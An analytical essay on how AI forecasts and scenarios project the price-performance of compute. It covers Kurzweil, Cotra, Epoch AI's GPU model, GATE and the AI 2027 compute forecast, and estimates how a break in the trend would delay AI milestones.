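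Nvidia has mostly kept to its recent release dates. A design flaw delayed the first Blackwell chips by some months in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $7.7 billion on them in the last quarter of that year. The improved version came slightly ahead of schedule, with $9.4 billion of sales in the second quarter of 2025.

The performance claims are harder to compare with measured trends. NVIDIA claims in *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* that Blackwell produces up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as the H100's generation when running the language model DeepSeek-R1, and that Rubin will produce up to ten times as much as Blackwell. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, the B300, a Blackwell chip, does only about 1.5 times as much work per watt as the H100.

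The two comparisons measure different things. Nvidia's 50-fold figure is a best case for a complete system running one model, and it includes gains from 4-bit numbers, faster memory and better links between chips. A customer with exactly that workload may see much of the gain, but one who needs 16-bit arithmetic will see very little. A forecaster who treats 50-fold as the normal improvement between generations will be far too optimistic.

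Launch dates are also a poor guide to when most buyers will benefit. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, but Blackwell did not account for most spending on AI chips until the second quarter of 2025. Axios, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Rubin should supply only a small fraction of computing power in 2026 and more than half in 2027. If so, performance per dollar could again stay nearly flat for several quarters and then rise sharply.

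## How have AI forecasts and scenarios projected the price of compute?

Since 2020, several leading AI forecasts have assumed that computing power per dollar will grow by about 30 to 40 percent a year, which is close to measured rates. They differ mainly on when that growth will slow. The longer-range forecasts include an upper limit on hardware price-performance, while the shorter-range ones mostly keep it growing steadily and attribute any slowdown in total compute to the number of chips. Ray Kurzweil's earlier and more famous forecast took its future clock speeds directly from the ITRS.

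### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The computation a developer can buy equals its spending multiplied by price-performance, so their growth factors multiply. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. Price-performance grew about 1.5-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. The remaining factor of about 3.4 must have come mostly from larger budgets.

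A forecaster can therefore predict total computation correctly with a wrong price assumption, if an error in projected spending offsets it. The price assumption has to be tested separately from the budget.

### Kurzweil's chart of clock speeds

Kurzweil, an American inventor, built *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) around a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that the price-performance of computing grows exponentially and that the growth rate itself rises over time. He argues that each technology eventually runs out of improvements, which gives researchers a reason to develop the next one, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counts integrated circuits as the fifth such technology and expects three-dimensional chips to follow. His theory predicts that the overall trend will continue even when one technology stalls, at least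 until computing reaches physical limits late this century.

One of the book's charts shows the clock speed of microprocessors. According to its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, the values for 1976 to 1999 come from a study of personal computer prices, and those for 2001 to 2016 come from the 2002 update of the ITRS. The note calls both sets of values "data", although more than ten of the years they cover were still in the future when the book appeared.

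The 2001 edition of the ITRS, which the update revised, projected a clock speed for 2016 that was about seven times too high. Its contributors had warned against treating such projections as certain, but a chart that joins the projections to past measurements leaves out that warning.

In his 2010 self-assessment, Kurzweil wrote that the book's graphs "are themselves predictions" and that the trends had continued "right on track" up to 2008. He was judging many measures together, and the accompanying text does not single out clock speed. His claim cannot be right for the clock-speed chart, because by 2007 the 2001 edition's projection was already more than twice the speed of Intel's fast desktop chips.

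Kurzweil's broader claim about price-performance has held up better, because chipmakers found other ways to improve price-performance after clock speeds stalled. His claim that growth would accelerate has not held up, since even for parallel work on ordinary processors, performance per dollar grew more slowly after 2004 than in the years just before.

Luu, a blogger who followed the ITRS at the time, argues that Kurzweil looked at the shape of curves and ignored what produced them. Luu says Kurzweil fitted a curve to data on silicon chips plus one much older point, which made growth seem to accelerate. Chipmakers were also racing to beat the roadmap's schedule, so transistors briefly shrank faster than usual. Luu recalls that engineers knew this pace could not last, and that they expected Dennard scaling to end so widely that undergraduate courses covered it.

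That recollection fits the roadmaps' own warnings about power. But on clock speed, Kurzweil did consult the engineers' published numbers, which were wrong. He could have avoided the error only by reading the chapters on power and noticing that they conflicted with the tables.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* separately criticizes Kurzweil for defending his predictions by reinterpreting them afterwards. In 2005, he said that computers would "disappear" by 2010, which turned out to mean that many would be small and built into other things. A numerical chart is harder to reinterpret, so it is a fairer test.

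### Forecasts based on the human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) estimates how much computing power it would take to simulate a human brain, and extrapolates hardware trends to estimate when that much might be available. The requirement differs by many powers of ten depending on how much biological detail the simulation has to include. At 40 percent growth a year, each extra factor of ten takes about seven years. The projected date can therefore vary by decades depending on which level of detail is necessary, even if the hardware trend is correct.

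Cotra's "biological anchors" report (2020) bases its forecast on training rather than simulation. It uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. One comparison is with the human brain, which Cotra estimates performs roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 30 years of life. The report then projects when a developer could afford enough computation to train such a system, using separate assumptions about hardware prices, spending and better algorithms.

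Cotra's central assumption about hardware was that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, equivalent to a 32 percent annual gain in price-performance. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra expected gains from smaller transistors, specialised chips and cheaper production to level off after about a millionfold improvement on 2020. At a steady 32 percent a year, that would take about 50 years.

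The assumed rate has held up well so far. It matches the growth calculated from Pilz and colleagues' data on leading AI supercomputers and is somewhat below Epoch AI's more recent figure for chip sales. The ceiling is much too far away to test.

### A physical limit on transistors

Epoch AI's 2022 model of GPU performance, based on transistor size and the number of cores, implies a much closer limit. Epoch chose these two factors from about 150 GPU characteristics, looking for those that cause higher speed and change predictably over time. The number of cores alone accounts for 94 percent of the variation in speed, and transistor size alone for 51 percent. The two overlap heavily because smaller transistors leave room for more cores.

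The model has two parts. One estimates a GPU's speed from these two factors, and the other projects each factor forward until it reaches a limit:

- **Transistor size.** The researchers assume a hard floor near 0.7 nanometres, but they think shrinking could stop earlier. They therefore draw the limit from a probability distribution that lies mostly below 3 nanometres.
- **Number of cores.** After transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit in more cores by building each one from fewer transistors. The lowest figure in the data is about 600,000 transistors per core, or about 2.4 million for GPUs used in machine learning. The researchers draw this limit from a distribution too.

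Each of the model's 1,000 runs uses different draws. In each run, performance grows steadily until transistors stop shrinking, then more slowly until cores cannot get any simpler, and then not at all. The median date is 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second, and the model's range for the final plateau is 2027 to 2035.

This is a forecast of speed per chip, and the researchers made a mistake when converting it to price-performance. Assuming constant chip prices and three years of use, they put the final price-performance at 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar. But that is roughly the total number of operations a chip running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs in three years, so the figure would be correct only if the chip cost one dollar. For a $10,000 chip, the result is 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

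The model has been wrong in both directions. It assumes that transistors will keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years, but they have shrunk more slowly. Designers have also found large gains from sources other than the model's two factors, and one chip has already reached the low end of the projected plateau. The researchers acknowledged that they had not explicitly modelled heat and that the forecast applied only to the current kind of GPU.

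To support their limit, they cited the 2022 IRDS, whose contributors expected feature sizes to level off around 2028. By late 2025, those contributors expected shrinking to continue into the 2030s. Kurzweil's chart had also used an industry roadmap that its contributors later changed.

### GATE makes progress depend on research

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of what would happen as AI took over more human work. Users can run it online with their own assumptions. It treats spending on chips separately from hardware efficiency, H, the number of operations a year that one dollar of hardware can perform.

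The starting value is 10¹⁸, taken from Nvidia's H100. H then grows at the rate

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ × (log Hmax − log H) ÷ (log Hmax − log H₀)

where I is annual spending on hardware research, H₀ is the starting efficiency and Hmax is the highest possible one. θ sets the initial speed. The default values of φ and λ are 0.0769 and 0.14, so each improvement makes the next one slightly harder, while extra research money helps, but much less than proportionally.

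In the model, efficiency initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 27.5 percent a year. That amounts to about 32 percent over a full year and a doubling every 2.5 years, as in Cotra's report. After a tenfold improvement, growth would be about a third slower if research spending stayed the same. Raising research spending tenfold would make up most of the difference.

By default, the ceiling is 100,000 times the starting efficiency. Epoch AI derived it from an estimate of the best energy efficiency that today's type of chip could reach, assuming that electricity costs one cent per kilowatt-hour and chips last ten years. However, the calculation uses the limit for 4-bit arithmetic, while the starting H100 figure is for 16-bit. Epoch AI estimates that the 16-bit limit is about 16 times lower. Part of the projected gain therefore comes from a change of number format, which chipmakers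 can make only once. Users can move the model's ceiling by a factor of 100 in either direction, far more than this discrepancy.

In GATE, chips also cost more when buyers expand their stock quickly. With the default settings, a unit of computing power costs about 3.8 times as much when buyers add half the existing stock in a year as when they expand very slowly, and ten times as much when they add the equivalent of the whole stock.

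These penalties look too severe for recent years. According to Epoch AI, the world's total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and prices did not rise anywhere near tenfold, perhaps partly because AI chips at first used only a small part of the most advanced factory lines, so manufacturers could switch capacity from other products. That becomes harder as AI's share grows, and the shortage of early 2026 suggests that fast expansion eventually raises prices.

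### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass humans. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets out the computing power behind the scenario in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same processing power.

In the forecast, the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Two factors produce this growth:

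- **Better chips.** Performance for a given area of silicon rises 1.35-fold a year. Dean took this rate from Epoch AI's historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's plans. The Rubin generation would be about six times as fast as the H100 but use about 2.4 times as much silicon, which leaves a gain of 2.5-fold in three years, or 1.36-fold a year.
- **More chips.** The total area of AI chips produced grows 1.65-fold a year. Dean expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production, not the factories that make the logic chips.

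The leading AI company's computing power would grow faster, at 3.4-fold a year, because its share of the world's total would also rise. Dean expects price-performance to improve about 1.4-fold a year, so the company's spending would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year. Dean gives the improvement as 1.5-fold at one point, but only 1.4 fits the other two numbers. From 2024 to 2027, the computation a dollar buys would increase about 2.7-fold, and the company's budget would rise roughly 14-fold.

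Dean expects growth in chip production to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, because AI chips would need so much of the world's advanced factory capacity. Dean gives no corresponding limit for price-performance, and the forecast adds a small extra gain for 2027 because AI systems would help to design specialised chips.

So far, the hardware has arrived faster than Dean expected. Dean forecast that production of AI computing power would grow 2.2-fold in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that 3.1 times as much was sold as in 2024. Price-performance also improved slightly faster up to 2025 than the 40 percent a year Dean assumed, although rental prices rose in early 2026.

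Spending was close to the forecast in 2025 but was expected to exceed it in 2026. Dean projected that the leading company would spend $16 billion on computing in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

### The AI Futures Project's updates

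The group has since replaced the models behind *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, moved its forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. The group said a main reason was that it now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. They also expected growth in training compute to slow. Progress had lagged behind the scenario even though chip supply was ahead of it, so a good compute assumption did not guarantee a good forecast of AI progress.

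In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate again, to between 70 and 90 percent. The group's model uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms, so it can represent slower data centre construction without needing a separate figure for the price of a chip. The group had not updated the model's input data since December 2025, and Halstead had since become more optimistic about spending. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production. Halstead adjusted for this by hand, because including it would make a very slow transition to expert-level AI much less likely.

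In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They changed their forecasts because METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Neither this change nor the one in December 2025 came mainly from a new view of hardware prices.

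### Scenarios written for policymakers

Official projections often describe total computation without giving a price. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert report backed by 30 governments, projected that if recent trends continued, developers would train some models in 2030 with about 10,000 times as much computation as the largest models of 2023. If price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, it would supply only about a factor of 10 over those seven years. The remaining factor of nearly 1,000 would have to come mainly from larger budgets. Dean estimates that training GPT-4 cost about $100 million, so increasing spending by that factor would bring the cost of one model to almost $100 billion.

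Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, an unofficial document written with policymakers in mind, accompanies a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI. It measures AI computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power and projects a rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Annual growth would slow from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold in 2031, mainly because manufacturers could not get enough EUV lithography machines.

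The forecast includes an estimate of the supply of those machines as a check on this projection. About 700 would exist by 2031, enough in theory to produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips between 2026 and 2031. If half of that capacity went to AI, the total would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly above the projection.

Gigawatts are useful for planning power grids, but they don't show what computation will cost. A gigawatt of newer chips does more work than a gigawatt of older ones, so computing power can keep growing quickly while growth in electrical capacity slows. The forecast is not independent evidence for a slowdown, because it adjusts the AI Futures Project's figures in line with that group's unpublished work.

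### Constant rates, distributions and slowdowns

| Forecast | Computation per dollar | How it treats the trend | Spending or number of chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Grows at a rising rate | Curve through past data | Not part of the trend | Only within one technology |
| Cotra (2020) | Doubles every 2.5 years | Steady rate up to a ceiling | Separate projection of spending | After a gain of about a millionfold |
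| Epoch AI's GPU model (2022) | Follows speed per chip, at constant chip prices | Distribution of physical limits | Not included | Growth stops between 2027 and 2035 |
| *GATE* (2025) | Grows 32% a year at first | Depends on research spending | Separate model of investment | Gradual, towards a ceiling |
| Dean (2025) | Grows 40% a year | Constant rate | Leading company's spending grows 2.4-fold a year | In chip production, after 2027 |
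| Lifland and colleagues (August 2026) | No separate figure | Part of "effective compute" | Data series from December 2025 | Model can include one |
| Europe 2031 (2026) | No figure | Not covered | Capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, falling to 1.25-fold | In capacity, by 2031 |

Only the GPU model gives a probability distribution for when hardware progress will end. GATE gives a wide range for the ceiling on efficiency, but each run uses a single value, which efficiency approaches smoothly.

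The GPU model also comes closest to the break that ended the rise in clock speeds, since its growth stops completely within a few years. Cotra and GATE both assume that progress fades over decades. Dean and Europe 2031 project a much earlier slowdown, but in chip supply. None of these forecasts has price-performance growth dropping to a much lower rate within the next few years and then continuing at that rate, which is roughly what happened to single-processor performance after 2004.

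### Why forecasters prefer smooth trends

A smooth trend often fits past data about as well as anything more complicated. When Epoch AI's researchers built their GPU model, they tested whether curved trends described the history of each factor better than a constant growth rate, and found no meaningful improvement. Adding a second term to the combined model usually made its predictions implausible, and in one version performance fell below its current level. This is a good reason not to add curves for their own sake. But the data ran from 2006 to 2021, after clock speeds had already stalled, so the researchers could not use it to determine how often trends break like that.

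A short horizon also makes it more reasonable to assume a constant rate. Dean was looking less than three years ahead, and Nvidia had already announced or planned many of the chips that buyers would use in that time. A constant rate over those years mostly summarizes products in development. It gives much less support to a forecast for the 2030s.

Kurzweil expects long-run continuity because, he argues, researchers replace each exhausted technology with another. That correctly describes several past changes, but it doesn't explain why a replacement should arrive on time or suit the same programs. GPUs, for example, helped only with work that programmers could divide among many small cores.

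Some critics instead dispute the assumption that spending will grow smoothly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors who are unsure of the returns will not commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They will invest in steps and wait to see how much revenue each new generation of AI brings in. Larger projects also take longer to build, so each step takes longer than the last.

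OpenAI's plans fit a mild version of this argument. Its data centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and its internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 implies growth of about 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch AI still expected the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026, because each new chip does more work for the same money and electricity.

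## How likely is another break, and what would it do to an AI scenario?

If the price-performance of AI chips slowed as sharply as single-processor performance did after 2004, a milestone five years away would arrive about nine months late. This assumes that AI developers would keep raising their spending as fast as they do now. If their spending stayed flat, the same slowdown would more than double the wait. Nobody has a reliable probability for such a break. Past trends in technology costs suggest very roughly 10 to 20 percent over five years, and there are reasons to go somewhat higher for AI chips.

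### What a break would do to the date

Let s be the factor by which spending on hardware grows each year, and p the factor for price-performance. If the length of a training run stays fixed, training compute grows by a factor of s × p a year. If p falls to a lower value, p′, a milestone that was T years away arrives after

T′ = T × ln(s × p) ÷ ln(s × p′)

Suppose training compute grows 3.55-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, so spending grows 2.54-fold. If growth in price-performance then drops to 1.2-fold and spending keeps growing at the same rate, training compute grows 3.04-fold a year. A compute milestone that was five years away at the original rate now takes 5 × ln 3.55 ÷ ln 3.04, or 5.7 years, which is about eight months late. If spending is flat, training compute grows only as fast as price-performance, and the same slowdown delays a milestone that was five years away to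 5 × ln 1.4 ÷ ln 1.2, or just over nine years.

The latest measured rates are higher. Frontier training compute is growing 5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, so spending has to grow about 3.4-fold a year. This is consistent with a separate estimate by Epoch AI that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. If annual price-performance growth dropped from 1.49-fold to 1.2-fold, the logarithmic growth rate would fall by 54 percent, the same proportion as when single-processor performance growth slowed from 52 to 21 percent a year.

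| What is growing | Growth per year before the break | Growth in spending | Growth per year after the break | A milestone five years away takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, first example | 3.55× | 2.54× | 3.04× | 5.7 years |
| Training compute, latest rates | 5× | 3.36× | 4.03× | 5.8 years |
| New AI computing power sold worldwide | 2.5× | 1.68× | 2.01× | 6.5 years |
| Flat spending, first example | 1.4× | 1× | 1.2× | 9.2 years |
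| Flat spending, latest rates | 1.49× | 1× | 1.2× | 10.9 years |

The third row uses Epoch's figure for the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter. This figure matters for scenarios in which companies run huge numbers of AI systems, which takes far more hardware than training one. Spending on all chips grows more slowly than spending on the largest training runs, so improvements in price-performance account for more of the total growth, and a break would cause a longer delay, about 19 months.

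For frontier training, the nine-month delay is no larger than the uncertainty in the measurements. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4-fold to 6-fold for the growth of training compute. If the true rate is 4-fold, a milestone that looks five years away at the central estimate is 5.8 years away, even without a break.

These calculations also assume that the break starts immediately. If it came after three of the five years, it would stretch only the last two, causing a delay of about four months. Even an immediate break would delay a milestone one year away by only two months. Whether chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate therefore matters very little for a scenario set in 2027, but a good deal for one set in the mid-2030s.

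Developers could also keep to the schedule by spending more. If performance per dollar grew 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold, after five years they would need about three times the budget to buy the same computation. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have hardware worth $200 billion if trends continued. In their data, performance per dollar grew about 1.32-fold a year. If that rate fell to 1.2-fold from March 2025, the hardware for an equally powerful machine would cost about $325 billion.

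### If spending slows too

The rows of the table describe different milestones. Over five years, growth of 5-fold a year multiplies training compute by 3,125, but growth of 1.49-fold a year multiplies it by only 7. Measuring the effect of flat spending requires a fixed milestone. A 3,125-fold increase takes 20 years instead of five at 1.49-fold a year, and 44 years at 1.2-fold.

A milder slowdown in spending is easier to imagine. If spending grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold, the 3,125-fold increase would take 10 years with price-performance on trend and almost 14 after a break. The slower spending would add more delay than the break, but it would also lengthen the delay the break causes, because a larger share of the growth would come from price-performance.

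Spending may slow because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre for them takes one to two years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. If the 2025 trend continued, a leading company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for lead times, Epoch estimates about 2035 instead. It also gives reasons for doubt, including that Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

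There was little sign of this slowdown in 2026, when OpenAI expected to triple its spending on computing power. According to an August case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. This evidence covers the next year or two, but the flat-spending rows are mostly about the 2030s.

### From less compute to slower AI

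A delay in computing power need not delay AI capabilities by the same amount. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate the delay in capabilities that would result. They used METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

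In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, so a slowdown in compute slows both. Since time horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving one halves the other. As a check, which they do not consider decisive, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about a 10,000-fold range, though it levelled off somewhat at the top.

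They then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. In that case, AI agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

All of that delay comes from spending. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computation per dollar keeps improving at its rate from 2018 to 2025, so a break in price-performance would add to the delay. OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so the horizon doubled about once for every doubling of compute. If that relationship held and spending stayed flat, the horizon would double every 21 months if price-performance grew 49 percent a year, and every 46 months if it grew 20 percent.

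The model's weak point is that it treats compute as the only input to better algorithms, so in the model, AI systems that do research cannot speed up progress by themselves. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress, the model overstates how much a hardware slowdown would delay AI, at least while researchers have enough compute to test the ideas that AI systems produce.

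### How uncertain is a steady trend?

So far the growth rate has been a known number that someone changes by hand. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far real technologies stray from their trends. They describe the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in cost, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock is random, with a typical size K. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises expected costs in every later year. If costs instead scattered around a fixed trend line, a bad year would have no lasting effect.

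To make a forecast, one estimates the drift from the past m years and extends it from the latest value. The estimate is just the total change in log cost divided by m, so only the first and last data points affect it. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

apart from a correction for small samples. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having estimated the drift from limited data, and it dominates when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. With ten years of data, the bracket is 7.5 for a forecast five years ahead and 60 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error is nearly three times as large.

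Farmer and Lafond tested this on technologies from beer to DNA sequencing. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead, by fitting the trend to the few years before each date, and compared them with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but they were larger. To match them, Farmer and Lafond had to let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, which roughly doubled the predicted squared error. They also found some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

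Some of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied had gone through breaks, but they conclude that such breaks are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". Their choice of data makes this conclusion look a little stronger than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. That makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but someone forecasting in real time doesn't know which ones will stop improving.

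### Time or production?

An extrapolation over time is only one possible rule. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six rules on 62 technologies, again by forecasting from past dates. The two main ones were

- **A generalised Moore's law**, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year.
- **Wright's law**, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 for aircraft.

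Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. For every rule, the square root of the error in log cost grew from a sizeable starting error by about 0.025 with each additional year ahead. A rule combining time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When either Wright's or Moore's law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

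The two rules perform alike because production of most technologies grows exponentially. If production grows by a steady percentage each year, a fixed saving per doubling of production is also a fixed saving per year. The rules give different forecasts when production growth changes, as it would if AI spending slowed.

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold. If Wright's law holds, performance per dollar has risen roughly as the cube root of cumulative production, since ln 1.49 ÷ ln 3.3 is about one third. The computing power produced equals spending times performance per dollar, so if s and p are the annual growth factors of those two quantities, in the long run p = (s × p)^(1/3), which gives p = √s. On this rough calculation, if spending on all AI chips grew 1.5-fold a year instead of the 2.2-fold that these figures imply, performance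 per dollar would grow about 22 percent a year instead of 49 percent. If spending stayed flat, steady exponential improvement would eventually end.

The exponent is based on only a few years of data, so the exact figures mean little. The link between spending and price-performance is more important. If Wright's law holds, a slowdown in spending can itself cause a break in price-performance, and the rows of the first table that combine flat spending with price-performance growth of 1.2-fold or more would be too optimistic.

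### A forecast of clock speed from 2003

Clock speed shows what happens to such a method when a trend breaks. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 ran at up to 740 kilohertz, according to Danowitz and colleagues, and Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2003 ran at 3.2 GHz, which is growth of 30 percent a year over 32 years. Starting from the 60-megahertz Pentium of 1993, as Tom's Hardware does, gives 49 percent a year, which happens to match the recent figure for AI chips.

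The forecast range also requires K, the typical yearly shock. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. In their fit, K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in logarithms. They used data on costs, not speeds, so this formula is only a stand-in. The table applies it to both starting points and gives 95 percent ranges.

| Data used | Growth per year | Forecast for 2010 | Range if shocks are independent | Range if shocks carry over | Actual |
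|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–2003 | 30% | 20 GHz | 5.7–70 GHz | 3.8–106 GHz | 3.6 GHz |
| 1993–2003 | 49% | 52 GHz | 5.9–460 GHz | 2.9–910 GHz | 3.6 GHz |

Both central forecasts are less accurate than the 2003 roadmap's 15.1 GHz, so the engineers' knowledge improved on plain extrapolation. Only the widest range, from 3 to 900 GHz, includes the actual figure, and it is so wide that it rules out almost nothing.

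The error also kept growing. For 2016, the longer series gives a central forecast of 96 GHz and, with shocks that carry over, a range of about 8 to 1,100 GHz. Intel's chips ran at 4.0 GHz, below the bottom of that range. A forecaster using a random walk treats a few bad years as bad luck and expects growth to return to its old average. Growth didn't return to that average after 2004 because the average itself had changed.

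More data would have helped little. If the forecaster had tried again in 2010, with seven more years of almost flat clock speeds, the estimated drift would have fallen from 30 percent a year to 24, because it depends only on the first and last data points. The new forecast for 2016 would have been about 13 GHz, still more than three times the actual speed.

A forecaster who used only the five years up to 2010 would have found no growth in clock speed and forecast none, which was nearly right. But Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts generally improved as they used more years, up to 16, the most their data allowed them to test. A long history gives better forecasts while the trend holds but worse ones after a break, and the forecaster has to choose how many years to use before knowing which case applies.

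### The same method applied to AI chips

Performance per dollar rose 37-fold from Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to its GB300 of 2025. Applying the same method to this trend, with shocks that carry over, gives a central forecast of a further 7.4-fold gain over the next five years, with an 80 percent range of 1.6-fold to 34-fold. The chance that growth averages 20 percent a year or less is about 18 percent, or 11 percent if shocks are independent.

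The model contains no breaks, so that is the probability that ordinary bad luck alone produces the same result as a break. The estimate rests on two products and a borrowed figure for volatility. Still, it shows that even a forecaster who has never heard of Dennard scaling should put the probability of a slow five years above one in ten. A scenario with a single growth rate leaves out that possibility.

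A break would also be hard to recognise while it was happening. According to Epoch AI, chips bought in 2024 offered on average 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91 percent more than those bought in 2024. In mid-2024, after 18 nearly flat months, an analyst could reasonably have said that the trend had broken, just before the fastest growth in the series.

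### Do trends stop suddenly?

Statistical methods treat every technology alike, but there is also an argument specific to chips for expecting another break. Clock speed depended on falling voltages and ever shorter clock cycles, neither of which appeared in the series that people extrapolated, and it stalled abruptly when both trends ended. Price-performance also depends on changes that its trend line does not show, such as the move to smaller number formats, and some of these cannot continue for long.

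In 2021, Veedrac made a general claim: "When trends stop, they seem to do so suddenly, and because of physical constraints." In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a retrospective from late 2025, Veedrac was less sure how well it had held up. Growth in DRAM density had slowed abruptly, but density was still improving steadily, and by more than Veedrac had expected. The memory cells on logic chips had stopped shrinking altogether, which seemed to fit the claim better. But TSMC and Intel say their newest processes will fit nearly 20 percent more of this memory into the same area, so even that halt may be temporary.

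Energy efficiency has shown no break so far either. In 2021 a reader of Veedrac's original post gave a 65 percent chance that standard AI chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028. According to an estimate Veedrac got from Claude, the gain by late 2025 was about 2.9-fold in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. If the trend continued, the gain would be roughly eightfold by 2028.

A trend with several independent sources should slow in steps as it loses them. If three equal sources produced growth of 49 percent a year, losing one would leave 30 percent and losing two would leave 14 percent. Clock speed had two sources of growth. One of them, faster transistors, never ran out, but heat kept designers from using it. The comparison with clock speed therefore depends more on whether a single constraint could block several sources of improvement in AI chips than on how many sources there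 are. Memory bandwidth and electricity are the obvious candidates, because faster arithmetic, more silicon and smaller number formats are all worth less to a buyer who can't supply the chip with enough data or power.

### Will engineers find another route?

The usual reply is that engineers have always found another way. HPCwire's article on the final ITRS report quotes the roadmap's contributors confidently making this argument. They complained that publications had announced the end of Moore's law every five to ten years since the 1980s, while the industry moved from one scaling method to the next. They said the industry had changed its type of transistor circuit three times, equivalent scaling had replaced plain shrinking, and "3D Power Scaling", which meant stacking transistors in layers, was now taking off.

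This is largely right about transistor counts but less convincing about performance. The same article reports that doubling transistor counts had not raised performance much since Dennard scaling ended. Tom Conte, a leader of an IEEE project on new kinds of computing, said that the industry had been getting more transistors since 2005 but that "they're really not all that much better".

A replacement can arrive late or, like graphics processors, suit only some programs. Stacking in layers already worked for flash memory when the ITRS contributors wrote. A decade later, Veedrac still found the wider claim, that stacking could bring orders of magnitude of further scaling, too speculative to judge.

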